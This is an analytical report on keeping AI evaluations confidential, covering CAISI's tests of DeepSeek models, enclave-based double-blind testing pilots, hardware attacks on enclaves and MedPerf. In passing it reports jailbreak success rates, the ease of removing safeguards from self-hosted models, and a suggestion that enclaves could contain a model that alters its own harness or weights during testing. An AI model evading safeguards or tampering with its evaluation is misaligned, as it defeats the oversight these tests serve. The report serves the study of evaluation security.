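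A leak from one of these tests could do more harm than inflating a score. Bucknall and colleagues note that questions on subjects such as cybersecurity may themselves contain dangerous information, so an evaluator would have reason to hide them even if it never meant to reuse them.

### Running DeepSeek's models without DeepSeek

With open weights, the institute doesn't need the developer's permission, and the developer doesn't see the prompts. CAISI's first large evaluation of this kind, in September 2025, compared three DeepSeek models with four American ones on 19 benchmarks, some public and some private. *DeepSeek AI Models Are Easier to Hack Than US Rivals, Warn Researchers*, from TechRepublic, says CAISI ran the models from local copies of the weights and not through the vendors' APIs. This can be true only of the DeepSeek models and OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss, since GPT-5, GPT-5-mini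 and Claude Opus 4 are closed.

The difference may affect one of the most quoted results. With a common jailbreaking technique (a way of wording a request to bypass a model's training to refuse), DeepSeek's most secure model complied with 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American reference models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*. A downloaded model comes without the filters that a company may run on its own servers. If CAISI reached the closed American models through ordinary APIs, it may have tested them with their filters, which would then account for part of the gap. The comparison would still suit a business choosing between a hosted American model and a DeepSeek model on its own machines, but it would be a less fair measure of how well each company had trained its model to refuse.

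Running the weights locally also affects how to interpret a finding of censorship. NIST reports that the DeepSeek models repeated four times as many misleading Chinese government narratives as the American models did. If CAISI had used DeepSeek's own service, the company could have added or removed such answers at the server. If the answers came from the downloaded weights, anyone who builds on those weights gets them too.

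A jailbreaking score for an open-weight model applies only while whoever runs the model leaves its safeguards in place. CAISI found GLM-5.2, another Chinese open-weight model, potentially harder to jailbreak than earlier ones, but warned that people who host such a model themselves can get round its safeguards.

### The evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro

For its April 2026 evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro, CAISI (2026) ran the model itself on rented cloud processors, using the settings DeepSeek recommends. To check its setup, it repeated one of DeepSeek's published tests, a set of science questions called GPQA-Diamond, and got a matching result. NIST makes a similar check in its face test. CAISI's check is useful, but short science questions might not reveal a fault that appears only in long tasks with many steps.

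CAISI describes two of the suite's nine benchmarks as held out from developers. One was PortBench, CAISI's own unpublished test of rewriting software tools in a different programming language, and the other was the semi-private set of ARC-AGI-2. The table gives the share of tasks solved on six of the nine benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Held out? | DeepSeek V4 Pro | Claude Opus 4.6 | GPT-5.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
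| OTIS-AIME-2025 (mathematics) | No | 97% | 92% | 100% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science) | No | 90% | 91% | 96% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (software repair) | No | 74% | 79% | 81% |
| CTF-Archive-Diamond (hacking challenges) | No | 32%, partly estimated | 46% | 71% |
| PortBench (software translation) | Yes | 44% | 60% | 78% |
| ARC-AGI-2 semi-private (grid puzzles) | Yes | 46% | 63% | 79% |

By DeepSeek's own figures, V4 Pro was about as capable as Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were then about two months old. CAISI placed it level with GPT-5, which was about eight months old. The scores don't establish that contamination caused the gap. V4 Pro beats Opus 4.6 on the mathematics questions, roughly matches it on the science ones, and trails it by 16 and 17 points on the held-out tests, which is consistent with contamination. But it also trails by 14 points on the hacking challenges, which CAISI drew from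 an existing university platform. The model may be weaker at long tasks and unfamiliar puzzles than at exam questions, and DeepSeek may have chosen to report the tests that suited it. CAISI committed to its suite before seeing any results, so it could not have chosen tests based on how the model scored.

To reach a single figure, CAISI used a method from educational testing. It gives each model an ability θ and each task a difficulty δ, and assumes that the model solves the task with probability

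$$p = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(\theta-\delta)}}$$

It then rescales ability so that every 200 points triples the odds of solving a task. V4 Pro scored 800, Opus 4.6 scored 999 and GPT-5.5 scored 1,260. On a task that V4 Pro solves half the time, the odds of success are about 3 to 1 (75%) for Opus 4.6 and about 12.5 to 1 (93%) for GPT-5.5. CAISI gave its five subject areas equal weight, and ARC-AGI-2 was the only abstract reasoning test among the nine. With these weights, the two held-out tests would count for 30% of the total, so the eight-month gap depends partly on tests that outsiders can't inspect.

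Those two results are also the ones that most needed local running. CAISI could have sent the public questions to DeepSeek's API and probably got much the same scores. Sending PortBench would have shown an unpublished American government test to a Chinese company. (The American companies are another matter. CAISI had no open weights for GPT-5.5 or Opus 4.6, so unless it had some special arrangement, both developers have had PortBench tasks on their servers.)

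Having the weights did not help CAISI compare costs. It reported that V4 Pro ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive than GPT-5.4 mini, an American model of similar ability, depending on the benchmark. It calculated this from the two developers' token prices, and DeepSeek can change its prices without changing the weights.

### Why both sides want secrecy

Bucknall and colleagues argue that tests of closed models will stay unreliable until both sides can keep their secrets. They begin with a definition. Let *P* be the set of things a party wants to hide and *R* the set of things it needs from the other party. With *M* for the model's owner and *E* for the evaluator, there is a mutual privacy problem when

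$$P_M \cap R_E \neq \emptyset \quad \text{and} \quad P_E \cap R_M \neq \emptyset$$

In words, each side needs something that the other wants to hide.

They first show that evaluators need more than answers to prompts. With the probabilities a model assigns to each possible next token, an evaluator can measure its performance precisely without asking the same question repeatedly. With the training data, an evaluator can tell whether the model is reasoning or recalling something it has seen. GPT-4 impressed researchers by drawing a unicorn in TikZ, a language for making diagrams, but many TikZ drawings of animals were already online. Developers have commercial reasons to keep token probabilities and training data secret. Carlini and others have shown that token probabilities can reveal details of a model's internal structure, and better structures and training methods make models much cheaper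 to build.

Evaluators also have secrets, including their test questions and methods. If a developer learns that the evaluator will count only how many harmful messages a filter catches, the developer can raise that number by making the filter flag nearly everything.

The argument then depends on the developer wanting something that the evaluator is hiding, and this is its weakest step. Bucknall and colleagues say that developers need assurance that testers are staying within agreed limits and handling sensitive material safely, and may therefore watch the testers at work. Developers don't need to read the questions, and they could get much of this assurance without watching, for example by inspecting the evaluator's security or relying on a neutral intermediary that sees both sides. If those methods were good enough, the second half of the definition would no longer hold.

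An API would still deliver the questions to the developer, whether or not the developer needs them. The evaluator also has little bargaining power, since testing is mostly voluntary and a developer that dislikes the terms can refuse to take part. Bucknall and colleagues add that most technical proposals for safer testing protect only the developer. One requires the developer to read and approve all of the evaluator's code, and two others assume that the developer can see the whole audit.

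### How far contracts can help

Businesses routinely share secrets under contract, and auditors see confidential accounts without special cryptography. Bucknall and colleagues accept that a legal agreement could plausibly cover the risk that an evaluator uses token probabilities to extract details of a model. A similar agreement might also protect the test questions.

A developer can detect a breach by the evaluator much more easily than the evaluator can detect one by the developer. An evaluator that tries to extract a model has to send many unusual requests, which the developer can find in its logs. A developer that copies the questions does so inside its own data centre, so the evaluator may notice nothing until the next model scores higher, and the developer can attribute that to progress.

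An evaluator could improve its chances by holding some questions back. Suppose it splits 400 questions at random, sends 200 to the developer's API and keeps 200 that no developer has seen. When the next model arrives, it compares the scores on the two halves. If the model gets about half of each right, the standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200} + \frac{0.5 \times 0.5}{200}} = 0.05$$

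or 5 percentage points. The evaluator would need a gap of about 10 points to be reasonably confident of a leak. This would catch a developer that trained heavily on the questions but not one that gained 3 points from them, and the comparison uses up the unseen half.

Contracts may still be enough for some tests. When testers look for ways round a model's safeguards, they usually want the developer to see the successful attacks and fix them. After one outside test of a Claude model, Anthropic said it could have helped the testers find more concerning behaviour had it known more about their approach. Bucknall and colleagues quote this as an objection to their view and reply that developers could give testers more information instead. They may be right, but the example still shows that it is too strong to call mutual privacy "necessary" for evaluations in general. The case for it is most convincing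 when an institute wants to reuse a fixed set of questions on the next model.

### Deeper access without a copy

An evaluator can examine a model's internals without taking the weights away. *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (Tlaie and Farrell, 2025) distinguishes four levels of access to general-purpose AI (GPAI) models.

| Level | What the evaluator can do | Where the weights can stay |
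|---|---|---|
| Black-box | Send prompts and read answers | With the developer |
| Grey-box | Also see some internal values, such as token probabilities | With the developer |
| De facto white-box | Run any analysis on the model without copying its weights | With the developer |
| White-box | Inspect everything | With the developer, if the evaluator works on site, or with the evaluator |

Hurel and colleagues use three similar levels but have no separate level for de facto white-box access. With that access, an evaluator can search for hidden capabilities or backdoors that prompts might never reveal, while the developer keeps the only copy of the weights. But it doesn't hide the test from the developer, because the evaluator's code and data have to run on the developer's machines.

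Tlaie and Farrell prefer on-site testing, in which evaluators visit the place where the model runs, because the weights stay there. They consider compulsory visits unfeasible for now because governments might suspect foreign inspectors of spying, and because AI has no equivalent of the International Atomic Energy Agency, which inspects nuclear sites. They suggest voluntary visits in the meantime. However, on-site testing protects the developer's weights much better than it protects the evaluator's secret questions, which the evaluator would have to bring into the developer's building.

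The RUSI report is also mainly about the developer's secrets. Hurel and colleagues held three workshops with AI companies, evaluators and security specialists, with support from Google, and rated how much each type of access adds to each type of risk. They covered private and independent evaluators, not government regulators. They rated permission to change a model's internals as the most dangerous, because someone could plant a backdoor or remove the safeguards. Ordinary prompting was among the least dangerous overall, but they still gave it a medium rating for theft, because a rival can train its own model on the answers. OpenAI said in 2025 that DeepSeek may have done this with OpenAI's models.

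Hurel and colleagues recommend technical controls such as login details that expire automatically and "no-export" environments from which testers can't remove files. They also want contracts that require testers to destroy data afterwards and to report breaches. Most of these measures would be sensible in any setting, but they also recommend that test sessions be logged and reviewed, and that the developer look for suspicious patterns in testers' queries. A developer that reviewed the queries would see the test and so collect material that UK AISI wants it not to keep. Hurel and colleagues list shared standards for secure access among the next steps, and those standards will have to specify who may read the logs.

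### What it would take to hold the weights

If an institute held the weights itself, it could keep its questions private and make sure that nobody changed the model during the test. Developers resist this mainly because they can't take back a copied model the way they can cancel a password. In February 2023 Meta gave approved researchers access to its LLaMA model, and the complete model was soon on BitTorrent, a file-sharing network, as Hurel and colleagues recount.

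The institutes would also want the helpful-only version, which is the most dangerous copy to lose because it has no trained refusals for a thief to remove. A government building that held such versions from several companies would be an obvious target for foreign intelligence services. Tlaie and Farrell put state espionage at the top of their scale of attackers, but they also list more ordinary dangers, such as an evaluator who leaves login details in an unsecured folder.

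UK AISI already takes some of the precautions needed to hold a developer's weights. It limits information about each test to named people, uses code names for companies and tests, and hires specialists to try to break into its systems. These measures protect commercial information and test results. To protect weights, an institute would also need enough processors to run the model inside an isolated network, vetted staff to operate it, and logs of everyone who accessed the files. It would have to agree with the developer on when to delete the copy and who would pay if it leaked. It would probably also need the developer's software for running the model, which contains trade secrets too.

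Tlaie and Farrell recommend limiting how fast data can leave the network, which would make a model's weights slow to steal because the files are so large. At one megabit per second, a thief would need about 185 days to send out the 2,000 gigabytes of a trillion-weight model, or about 46 days after compressing it to a quarter of that size. A million tokens of test answers, roughly 4 megabytes of text, would take about half a minute, so the limit would hardly inconvenience the testers. It wouldn't stop an employee from carrying the weights out on a disk.

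Encryption inside an enclave might let an institute run a model without being able to read its weights. Small pilots tried this in 2024 and 2026. Tlaie and Farrell thought this was the most promising technical option, but in 2025 they did not know whether it would work for models with billions of weights.

### What the European Union can demand

Developers can refuse voluntary testing, but since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to use its powers under the European Union's AI Act against providers of general-purpose models. Under Article 92, the Commission's AI Office may evaluate a model to check whether its provider is complying with the law, if the provider's documents don't settle this, or to investigate risks serious enough to affect the EU as a whole. The Commission may request access through an API or other suitable technical means, including source code. A provider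 that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

The Commission can also appoint independent experts to carry out evaluations for it. Bucknall and colleagues see this as an early form of an accreditation scheme for evaluators. They warn that badly designed legal requirements could reverse today's imbalance of power and leave developers unable to protect their models.

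Article 92 does not mention weights or require a provider to hand over a sealed copy. Its reference to other technical means is broad, so the Commission might try to use it to demand more than API access, perhaps even on-site access. A provider would presumably object that the evaluation did not need a complete copy.

Companies that sign a separate, voluntary code of practice promise independent outside evaluators "sufficient access, information, time and resources", including access to a model's internals and to versions without safeguards where appropriate. But Hurel and colleagues point out that nobody has settled what "sufficient" means.

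The Commission's powers are better suited to overcoming a developer's refusal to cooperate than to keeping test questions secret. If the Commission tests a model through an API, it sends its questions to the company it is investigating, which also runs the model. That company has more reason than a voluntary partner to study the questions or adjust the model for the test. The threat of a fine may deter this, but only if the Commission has some way of detecting it.

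## Enclave tests that hide both the weights and the questions

An enclave encrypts its memory so that even the machine's operator can't read it. This could let an institute test a model without holding a readable copy of its weights. Google DeepMind announced a test of this kind in August 2026. In *Piloting the world's first double-blind AI evaluations*, Isaac, Messing and Lum (2026) use "double-blind" to mean that neither side sees the other's secret.

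### How an enclave works

Chip makers designed enclaves for customers who rent computers from a cloud company. The company can ordinarily read anything in its machines' memory. It could also run a different program from the one the customer requested and return false results. Trask and colleagues call these the problems of privacy and veracity, and an enclave is meant to solve both.

The manufacturer burns secret numbers into each chip. The chip uses them to derive a private key and a matching public key, and the manufacturer publishes a certificate for the public key so that anyone can check that a signature came from a genuine chip. If someone extracts the secret numbers, or the manufacturer mishandles the keys it uses to sign certificates, an ordinary computer can pass for an enclave.

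The chip creates another key each time an enclave starts, uses it to encrypt everything the enclave keeps in the machine's main memory, and destroys it when the enclave stops. Software inside the enclave encrypts whatever it saves to disk. An operator who copied the memory or took the disk would have only unreadable data.

For veracity, the enclave hashes its own software, which engineers call measuring it. The software comes in layers, from the firmware that starts the machine, through the operating system, to the program that runs the test. Each layer hashes the next before handing over control. A common way to combine the hashes is to keep a running value

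$$m_i = H\big(m_{i-1} \,\|\, H(L_i)\big)$$

where *L* is a layer of software, *H* is the hash function and ‖ means joining two strings end to end. If anyone alters a layer, its own hash changes and so does every running value after it. The enclave puts the measurements in a report and signs it with a key that the manufacturer's certificate covers. This signed report is the attestation.

### What each party checks before sending data

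A genuine attestation shows which software the enclave loaded, but that software may still be unsafe. Trask and colleagues give the example of an enclave that allows remote login, where an administrator could wait until the customer had checked the attestation, then log in and change the program. An enclave for two parties who distrust each other therefore needs an operating system with remote login, keyboard and screen disabled, and programs that can send data out only as agreed.

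The parties also need to know what the correct measurements are. Building a program often records details such as the date in the file, so two people who build the same source code can get different hashes. A reproducible build gives everyone an identical file, so anyone can build the published source code and compute the correct measurement. A participant can also leave this to an auditor it trusts. One honest outsider who gets a different result is enough to expose a substitution.

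Before releasing anything, each party checks the manufacturer's signature and compares every measurement with the expected one. Each party also sends the enclave a random number and checks that the report contains it, so that nobody can replay an old report. The report includes a public key that the enclave generated when it started. The party uses this key to set up an encrypted connection, so its data can go only to the enclave that produced the report, not to another machine with a copy of the report.

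The lowest layers run inside the processor and are closed-source, so nobody outside the chip maker can rebuild them. Trask and colleagues accept this because participants already rely on the same company's signature. They add that these layers are identical for every customer, so an operator can't prepare a special version for one victim.

### Seven steps to a double-blind test

Suppose two millionaires want to know who is richer without revealing their bank balances. They could agree on a short program, check that an enclave is running it, send in their balances and get back the name of the richer one. Testing an AI model is harder because parts of the program may be secret too. A developer's code for running its model can contain trade secrets, and an evaluator may want to hide how it marks the answers.

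OpenMined's PySyft, a free software package, takes the two sides through the following steps.

1. The developer gathers its weights and the code that runs them, the evaluator gathers its questions and its marking code, and they confirm that they want to go ahead.
2. One of them rents an enclave and starts it. That party can switch the enclave off but has no other special power over it.
3. Each party requests an attestation and checks it.
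4. If the two sets of code have to fit together closely, each party uploads a mock asset, such as a dummy model or invented questions in the right format. The other party writes its code using the mock. The parties can skip this step if the model has a standard interface.
5. Each party uploads its real asset and its code, and may redact parts of the code.
6. Each party reads what it can of the other's code and approves or rejects it.
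7. Once both have approved, the enclave runs the code and sends the result to whichever party they have agreed should receive it.

Joint approval also gives the evaluator some control over repeated attempts. If the evaluator approves only one run, the developer can't privately test 27 variants and announce the best.

Trask and colleagues point out that redacted code can still be reviewed, because even very secret model code consists of ordinary operations, such as adding and multiplying tables of numbers, and only the way the developer combines them is secret. A tool called syft-restrict checks that the redacted lines use only operations on an agreed allow-list, none of which can send data out of the enclave. The evaluator therefore knows that the hidden lines can't send its questions to the developer, even though it doesn't learn what those lines do.

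The allow-list seems to protect the evaluator better than the developer. Hidden marking code can leak data without a network connection, because its output leaves the enclave as the test result. In principle, it could copy part of the model into the digits of a score. The risk is tiny if the result is short. A score between 0 and 100 with one decimal place has 1,001 possible values, so it carries about 10 bits of information, while a single weight usually takes up 16. The risk to the developer is greater if the evaluator receives thousands of long answers.

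### The 2024 rehearsal with GPT-2

*Secure Enclaves for AI Evaluation*, by Trask, Yesilyurt and colleagues, describes a trial that OpenMined ran in 2024 with staff from Anthropic and UK AISI. The trial put neither organisation's secrets at risk because it used public substitutes. GPT-2, an old OpenAI model that anyone can download, replaced Anthropic's models, and five rows of CAMEL-bio, a public set of biology questions, replaced UK AISI's private data.

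Each organisation kept its asset and a mock version of it on its own servers. The enclave ran on Microsoft's Azure cloud, so the machine belonged to neither side. It used an AMD processor and an H100, NVIDIA's first graphics processor with enclave protection. Microsoft and NVIDIA ran the services that checked the attestation.

The participants, all on the same call, took 28 minutes and 3 seconds to write, approve and run the test. Transferring the assets into the enclave, running the code and returning the results took only 1 minute and 11 seconds, or about 4% of the total, and people spent the rest of the time agreeing on what to run.

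Half an hour is surely too low an estimate for a real test, since the pilot used five public questions and nobody risked losing anything. Trask and colleagues also planned to assess how long each organisation needed to get internal permission for the pilot, but they published no figure. With real weights and real questions, lawyers and security staff would want to read the code before any such call.

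The trial also let the outside researcher see GPT-2's entire architecture, a problem that redaction was later meant to solve. This did no harm because GPT-2 was public, but a commercial developer would object. Participants found that the process involved too much technical detail, and some suggested a simple sign that all was well, like the padlock in a web browser. This would save time, but someone would have to decide when the sign appears, and users would have to trust that decision.

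### Gemini in an enclave

For the 2026 pilot, Google DeepMind supplied the real, proprietary weights of Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite. Isaac and colleagues call the model "frontier class". That description is generous, because Flash-Lite was a small, cheap model from the previous year. Two institutes tested it with their own questions.

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, used prompts from AILuminate, a safety benchmark run by the industry consortium MLCommons. According to MLCommons' *What is the AILuminate benchmark?*, the benchmark has 12,000 public practice prompts and 12,000 private ones in each language. AVERI took its prompts from a reserve that no model had ever processed. These prompts were meant to get the model to help with subjects including chemical and nuclear weapons, cyberattacks, self-harm and violent crime. The Singapore AI Safety Institute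 (Singapore AISI) separately used a private set of prompts meant to elicit content that would be harmful in Singapore in particular.

The system ran on one Google Cloud machine with an H100 GPU and an Intel processor. Intel's enclave technology, TDX, protected the processor's memory. MLCommons had already helped test encrypted medical models in the same Google environment through its MedPerf platform. AVERI encrypted the prompts and decrypted the model's answers, and its own staff evaluated them. MLCommons uses a group of specially tuned models to produce its official grades, so AVERI's results may not be comparable with those grades.

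Trask and colleagues published no scores and didn't report how many prompts either institute used. They name version 1.0 of AILuminate in one place and version 1.4 in another. The paper shows that two outside institutes managed to complete a test, but not how safe the model is. Readers also can't compare Gemini's score in the enclave with its score on similar questions in an ordinary API test. A much worse result on the unused prompts would have suggested that the model had benefited from exposure to the older ones.

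Trask and colleagues' figure for the slowdown, less than 5%, comes from a 2023 NVIDIA article and isn't a result of the pilot either. They also report that computing overhead is no longer the main obstacle, and that legal agreements and code review now take up most of the effort, much as they did in 2024.

Half of the paper's 30 authors list Google as an affiliation, and Trask lists both Google and OpenMined. The paper still describes the pilot's shortcomings fairly openly.

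### When the tested company runs the cloud

Google's code for running Gemini depends on proprietary components. Rewriting it to use only open-source operations would have taken more engineering work than the project could take on, so AVERI could not inspect all of the code or rely on the allow-list for the rest. AVERI knew this and accepted the arrangement. Google's hidden code might have been able to store the prompts or pass them on, and AVERI had to rely on the surrounding system to prevent that.

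Google also made that surrounding system. The enclave ran the operating system of Google's Confidential Space, whose source code is public. Google publishes the expected measurements, and outsiders have validated the process that builds the system. But nobody else can reproduce an individual build, because the inputs include Google's private signing keys. AVERI could check that the enclave was running a version Google had published, but couldn't confirm for itself that this version came from the public source code.

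In the pilot, Google owned the model, ran the cloud and built the operating system. Its services also signed and verified the enclave's attestation. In the procedure that Trask and colleagues recommend, each party checks the chip maker's signature for itself.

This weakens the usual argument for enclaves, which is that a cloud company and a chip maker would have to collude to cheat a customer. If the cloud company also verifies the chip's report, it might be able to cheat alone, by vouching for a machine that was running something else. Isaac and colleagues write that Google "cannot see the evaluator's test prompts". More accurately, Google couldn't see them without deliberately subverting its own system.

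That is still much better than a promise not to keep logs. Contamination can happen by accident if a company stores API prompts for some ordinary reason and an engineer later adds them to the training data without knowing that they include a test. In the pilot, the prompts should never have reached an ordinary log in readable form. A deliberate breach would probably also need several employees' help, any of whom might report it, and Google would be risking a scandal over one safety benchmark.

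A company under investigation would have more reason to cheat, so the European Commission could not sensibly test a suspect model in an enclave that the company itself ran and vouched for.

Using another company's cloud, as in 2024, would help with this, but Google might not want to send Gemini's weights to a Microsoft data centre, even if they were encrypted. An easier improvement would be to stay on Google's cloud and have the evaluator, or someone it trusts, verify the chip makers' signatures directly. Trask and colleagues plan to revisit both the attestation and the unreproducible builds.

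### Attacks on the hardware

Even with perfect software, an enclave is only as secure as its chips. Chuang, Seto and colleagues (2026), in *TEE.fail*, describe an attack, first disclosed in October 2025, on the enclave technologies of Intel and AMD. (TEE stands for trusted execution environment, another name for an enclave.) They placed a device between the processor and its memory and watched the encrypted data going past. They built their equipment for under $1,000, mostly from second-hand parts, though earlier researchers had put the cost of such equipment at about $170,000.

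These processors encrypt memory deterministically, so the same data in the same place always looks the same when encrypted. An observer can therefore recognise repeated values without reading them, and in some programs the pattern of repeats reveals a secret. Chuang and colleagues used such patterns to recover one of the keys behind Intel's attestations, without breaking the encryption itself. With that key they could sign a false report for a computer that had no protection. They also passed NVIDIA's attestation while running AI programs outside any enclave.

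The weakness results partly from protecting so much memory. Intel's older enclaves used stronger encryption but covered at most 512 megabytes, far too little for a modern language model. The newer ones cover up to a terabyte. Intel told the researchers that an update could not change the way its current processors encrypt memory.

The attacker must be able to open the machine. According to Schneier (2025), in *New Attacks Against Secure Enclaves*, the attacker must also have taken control of the core of the operating system, and the attack takes three minutes. These conditions rule out most criminals, but not the company that owns the data centre.

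Neither chip maker treats this as a fault in its product. AMD says in *Compromising Trusted Execution Environments through DDR5 Memory Bus Interposition* (2025) that it plans no mitigations because physical attacks are out of scope for its technology. Intel (2025) stood by an earlier statement that such attacks are out of scope. Both had given the same answer to two similar attacks on an older type of memory, according to SecurityWeek's *New Attack Targets DDR5 Memory to Steal Keys From Intel and AMD*.

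The companies' position is reasonable, since they designed these enclaves for data centres whose operators guard the building. Chuang and colleagues conclude that users "must ensure they trust their cloud". But evaluators are interested in enclaves largely because they don't want to trust the cloud, particularly when it belongs to the company whose model they are testing.

Some users of enclaves now check that a machine is in a secure data centre, or accept only particular processors that they know to be in one. This should stop a stranger from passing off a doctored computer as an enclave. It would not protect AVERI against tampering by Google, because the doctored machine would be in Google's own data centre.

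A cloud company may be able to break into an enclave without opening the machine. Tom's Hardware's *Researchers attack AMD's Infinity Fabric to bypass hardware security protections with Fabricked* describes an attack on the AMD technology used in the 2024 pilot. Cloud companies control the firmware that starts the machine, and a malicious company could use it to read an enclave's memory and forge its attestation.

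Intel's *TDXRay* (2026) responds to research by a team from the University of California San Diego, the German research centre CISPA and Google on TDX, the technology used in the Gemini pilot. The researchers claim that a malicious host can infer secrets by watching how an enclave uses memory, without decrypting it. For example, if a program looks up each word of a prompt in a table, different words may lead it to different parts of memory. Intel replies that programmers can prevent this by following its guidance on writing such software. However, if the developer has redacted its code in a double-blind test, the evaluator would have trouble checking that the code follows the guidance.

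Leaks of this sort threaten the questions much more than the weights because the questions are much smaller. If an enclave leaked one kilobyte per second, a set of 12,000 prompts at 200 bytes each would escape in 40 minutes, while a model that filled the H100's 80 gigabytes of memory would take about two and a half years. An enclave with a slow leak could therefore protect the developer's weights well enough but fail to keep the evaluator's questions secret.

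### Bigger models and deeper tests

A single H100 has 80 gigabytes of memory, which is enough for a small model. A model with a trillion weights takes up 2,000 gigabytes, so it would need at least 25 H100s. Machines with H100s usually hold eight, so the model would have to run across at least four machines.

The machines would have to encrypt the intermediate results they exchange, because the cloud company controls the cables between them. Trask and colleagues warned in their report on the 2024 pilot that the timing of these exchanges could reveal proprietary information about the model, even if nobody could read the data. Every machine would also need its own attestation, and the two sides would have to agree on who schedules and pays for the cluster. Google's pilot team names such clusters as its next step.

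Pour Demain, a think tank in Brussels, has run GLM-5.1, a Chinese model with about 744 billion weights, in enclaves on eight graphics processors, according to *Auditing a frontier model without seeing its weights* (McCann-Sayles and Verma, 2026). Alejandro Tlaie led Pour Demain's work on this kind of testing. In 2025, he and Farrell did not know whether enclaves could handle models with billions of weights. McCann-Sayles and Verma's company, Tinfoil, supplied the enclaves and sells them, so it has a financial interest in the result. The trial showed that the method works at this size, but it put no secret weights at risk because anyone can download GLM-5.1.

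Besides asking questions, Pour Demain used vllm-lens, a UK AISI tool that copies out a model's internal values as it computes. An evaluator might use the tool to look for hidden behaviour. McCann-Sayles and Verma give these timings, apparently for a model other than GLM-5.1.

| How the model runs | Outside an enclave | Inside an enclave | Added by the enclave |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normally | 0.445 s | 0.494 s | 11.1% |
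| One operation at a time | 1.589 s | 2.114 s | 33.1% |
| One operation at a time, with vllm-lens | 1.567 s | 2.168 s | 38.3% |

For GLM-5.1 itself, the enclave added 6.7% to a normal run and 33.4% to one with vllm-lens. In a normal run, the main processor records the hundreds of operations needed for each token once, then signals the graphics processor to replay the recording. vllm-lens can't copy out values during a replay, so the main processor has to send the operations one by one. Each one crosses an encrypted link between the two chips, and the accumulated delays cause the larger overhead.

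The NVIDIA figure of less than 5% is about right, if slightly low, for plain question-and-answer tests, but much too low for this kind of inspection. An inspection inside the enclave takes nearly five times as long as a normal run outside it. Most of that slowdown comes from running one operation at a time, which would make the inspection take about three and a half times as long as a normal run even without the enclave.

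McCann-Sayles and Verma mention that developers may treat even the size of a weights file as confidential. The Gemini pilot revealed a little about Flash-Lite's size, because Google loaded the uncompressed weights onto a machine with a single 80-gigabyte graphics processor. If each weight takes two bytes and Google kept them all on that processor, the model probably has fewer than 40 billion weights.

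Trask and colleagues also speculate that enclaves could help contain very capable models during cybersecurity tests. They suggest that if a model altered its harness or its weights, the hash would no longer match the attestation and the machine would halt. This doesn't follow from the mechanism they describe, in which the enclave measures each layer as it loads. Those measurements would miss later changes, as in their own example of an administrator who logs in and changes the code after the report has gone out. To guard against tampering during a test, the enclave would have to keep measuring its software as it ran, or prevent changes altogether.

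### Proving a result to outsiders

McCann-Sayles and Verma write that attestation lets auditors know they are testing "the correct weights". An attestation can include a hash of the weights, which identifies the exact version an enclave ran. Like NIST's face recognition test, attestation can't show that customers get the same version.

*Attestable Audits* (2025), which also proposes using enclaves, aims to close this gap by letting users check that the model answering them is the one that passed the audit. The developer would have to run its commercial service in enclaves as well, which would add cost to every customer's request. Users would still be exposed to the hardware attacks.

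Zero-knowledge proofs don't require special hardware. A developer can use one to show that a model with a particular fingerprint produced particular answers, without revealing the weights. The proof relies on mathematics, so nobody has to trust a chip maker or a cloud company. But producing it takes vastly more computing than running the model, so the method is currently impractical for the largest models.

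The developer also has to know the questions to run the model and produce the proof, so the method can't keep a test secret from the developer. It suits a public test whose result people doubt, for instance because they suspect the developer of inventing the score. Other kinds of cryptography can compute on encrypted questions, but they are also extremely slow for models of this size.

### CAISI's agreement with OpenMined

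The US government is looking into the same methods. NIST's *CAISI signs CRADA with OpenMined to Enable Secure AI Evaluations* (March 27, 2026) announces a joint research agreement on testing AI systems when the data, models or benchmarks must stay confidential. The partners will use PySyft and its successors. NIST expects the results to inform voluntary standards and advice on how to measure AI systems, including their effect on workers' productivity.

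The announcement names no developer, model or date for a test, and the agreement doesn't require any company to put its weights in an enclave. The method would still be useful to CAISI, at least for keeping its unpublished PortBench tasks off developers' servers.

CAISI would also have to decide where to put the machine. In the developer's data centre, the questions would be exposed to the physical attacks that Intel and AMD don't claim to protect against. In a government building, the weights would be exposed to those attacks instead, so the developer would have to trust the government not to open the machine.

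## Sealed testing in medicine, vehicle emissions and voting machines

With MedPerf, an open platform from MLCommons, each hospital runs a developer's model on its own machines and its own patients' data, and only the results leave the hospital. Regulators of cars and voting machines have had to deal with two other problems that sealing a model doesn't solve. A product may detect that it is being tested, and the product people use may differ from the one the laboratory examined.

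### Sending the model to the hospital

Hospitals keep patient data private for reasons unrelated to fair testing. Karargyris, Umeton and colleagues (2023), in *Federated benchmarking of medical artificial intelligence with MedPerf*, list liability for theft or misuse, privacy laws in the United States and Europe, and the public's reaction if somebody linked a scan to a patient. An agreement to share data often takes several months or more to negotiate. A hospital that never sends its data out avoids much of this, and as a side effect the developer can't train on the test data.

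A MedPerf test begins with a committee, which may include doctors, regulators and patients' representatives. The committee chooses a clinical task, decides how to label the data and score the answers, and supplies three containers. The first puts a hospital's data into a common format and checks it for faults. The second holds an example model, which developers use as a pattern for their own. The third compares a model's output with the correct labels.

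Each hospital prepares and labels its own data, then registers a description of the dataset with MedPerf's server. Each developer puts a trained model in a container, uploads it to an online registry and asks the benchmark committee to admit it. Software at the hospital downloads the container, checks that it is the registered one and runs it on the local data. The container needs no network connection while it runs, so the hospital can tell exactly what comes out. A separate container writes a file of scores, and the hospital decides whether to upload it. MedPerf's server holds neither the patients' data nor the models.

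That last decision gives hospitals a veto over releasing results, which nobody has in NIST's face recognition test. A hospital could withhold a result that made its equipment or labelling look bad. Depending on the committee's rules, the developer may also help decide whether anyone else sees its scores. Readers of a MedPerf table therefore need to know how many results the participants withheld.

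Karargyris and colleagues also allow one organisation to take several roles, so a hospital could enter its own model in a test that includes data from its own patients. Some of those patients may also have been in the training data, so keeping the test data private doesn't ensure that the developer has never seen it.

The original design did little to protect the developer's model. Every participating hospital receives a working copy, so a model tested at 32 hospitals could leak from any of them. Karargyris and colleagues left technical protection to the model's owner and proposed a standard contract that would forbid reverse engineering.

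### Results from 32 hospitals

Academic groups ran MedPerf's first three trials, which covered outlining brain tumours and the pancreas on scans and recognising the stages of an operation on video. The first two used public datasets in place of hospitals, so they showed that the software worked but had no private data to protect. The third used private surgical videos. Further experiments ran MedPerf in the cloud.

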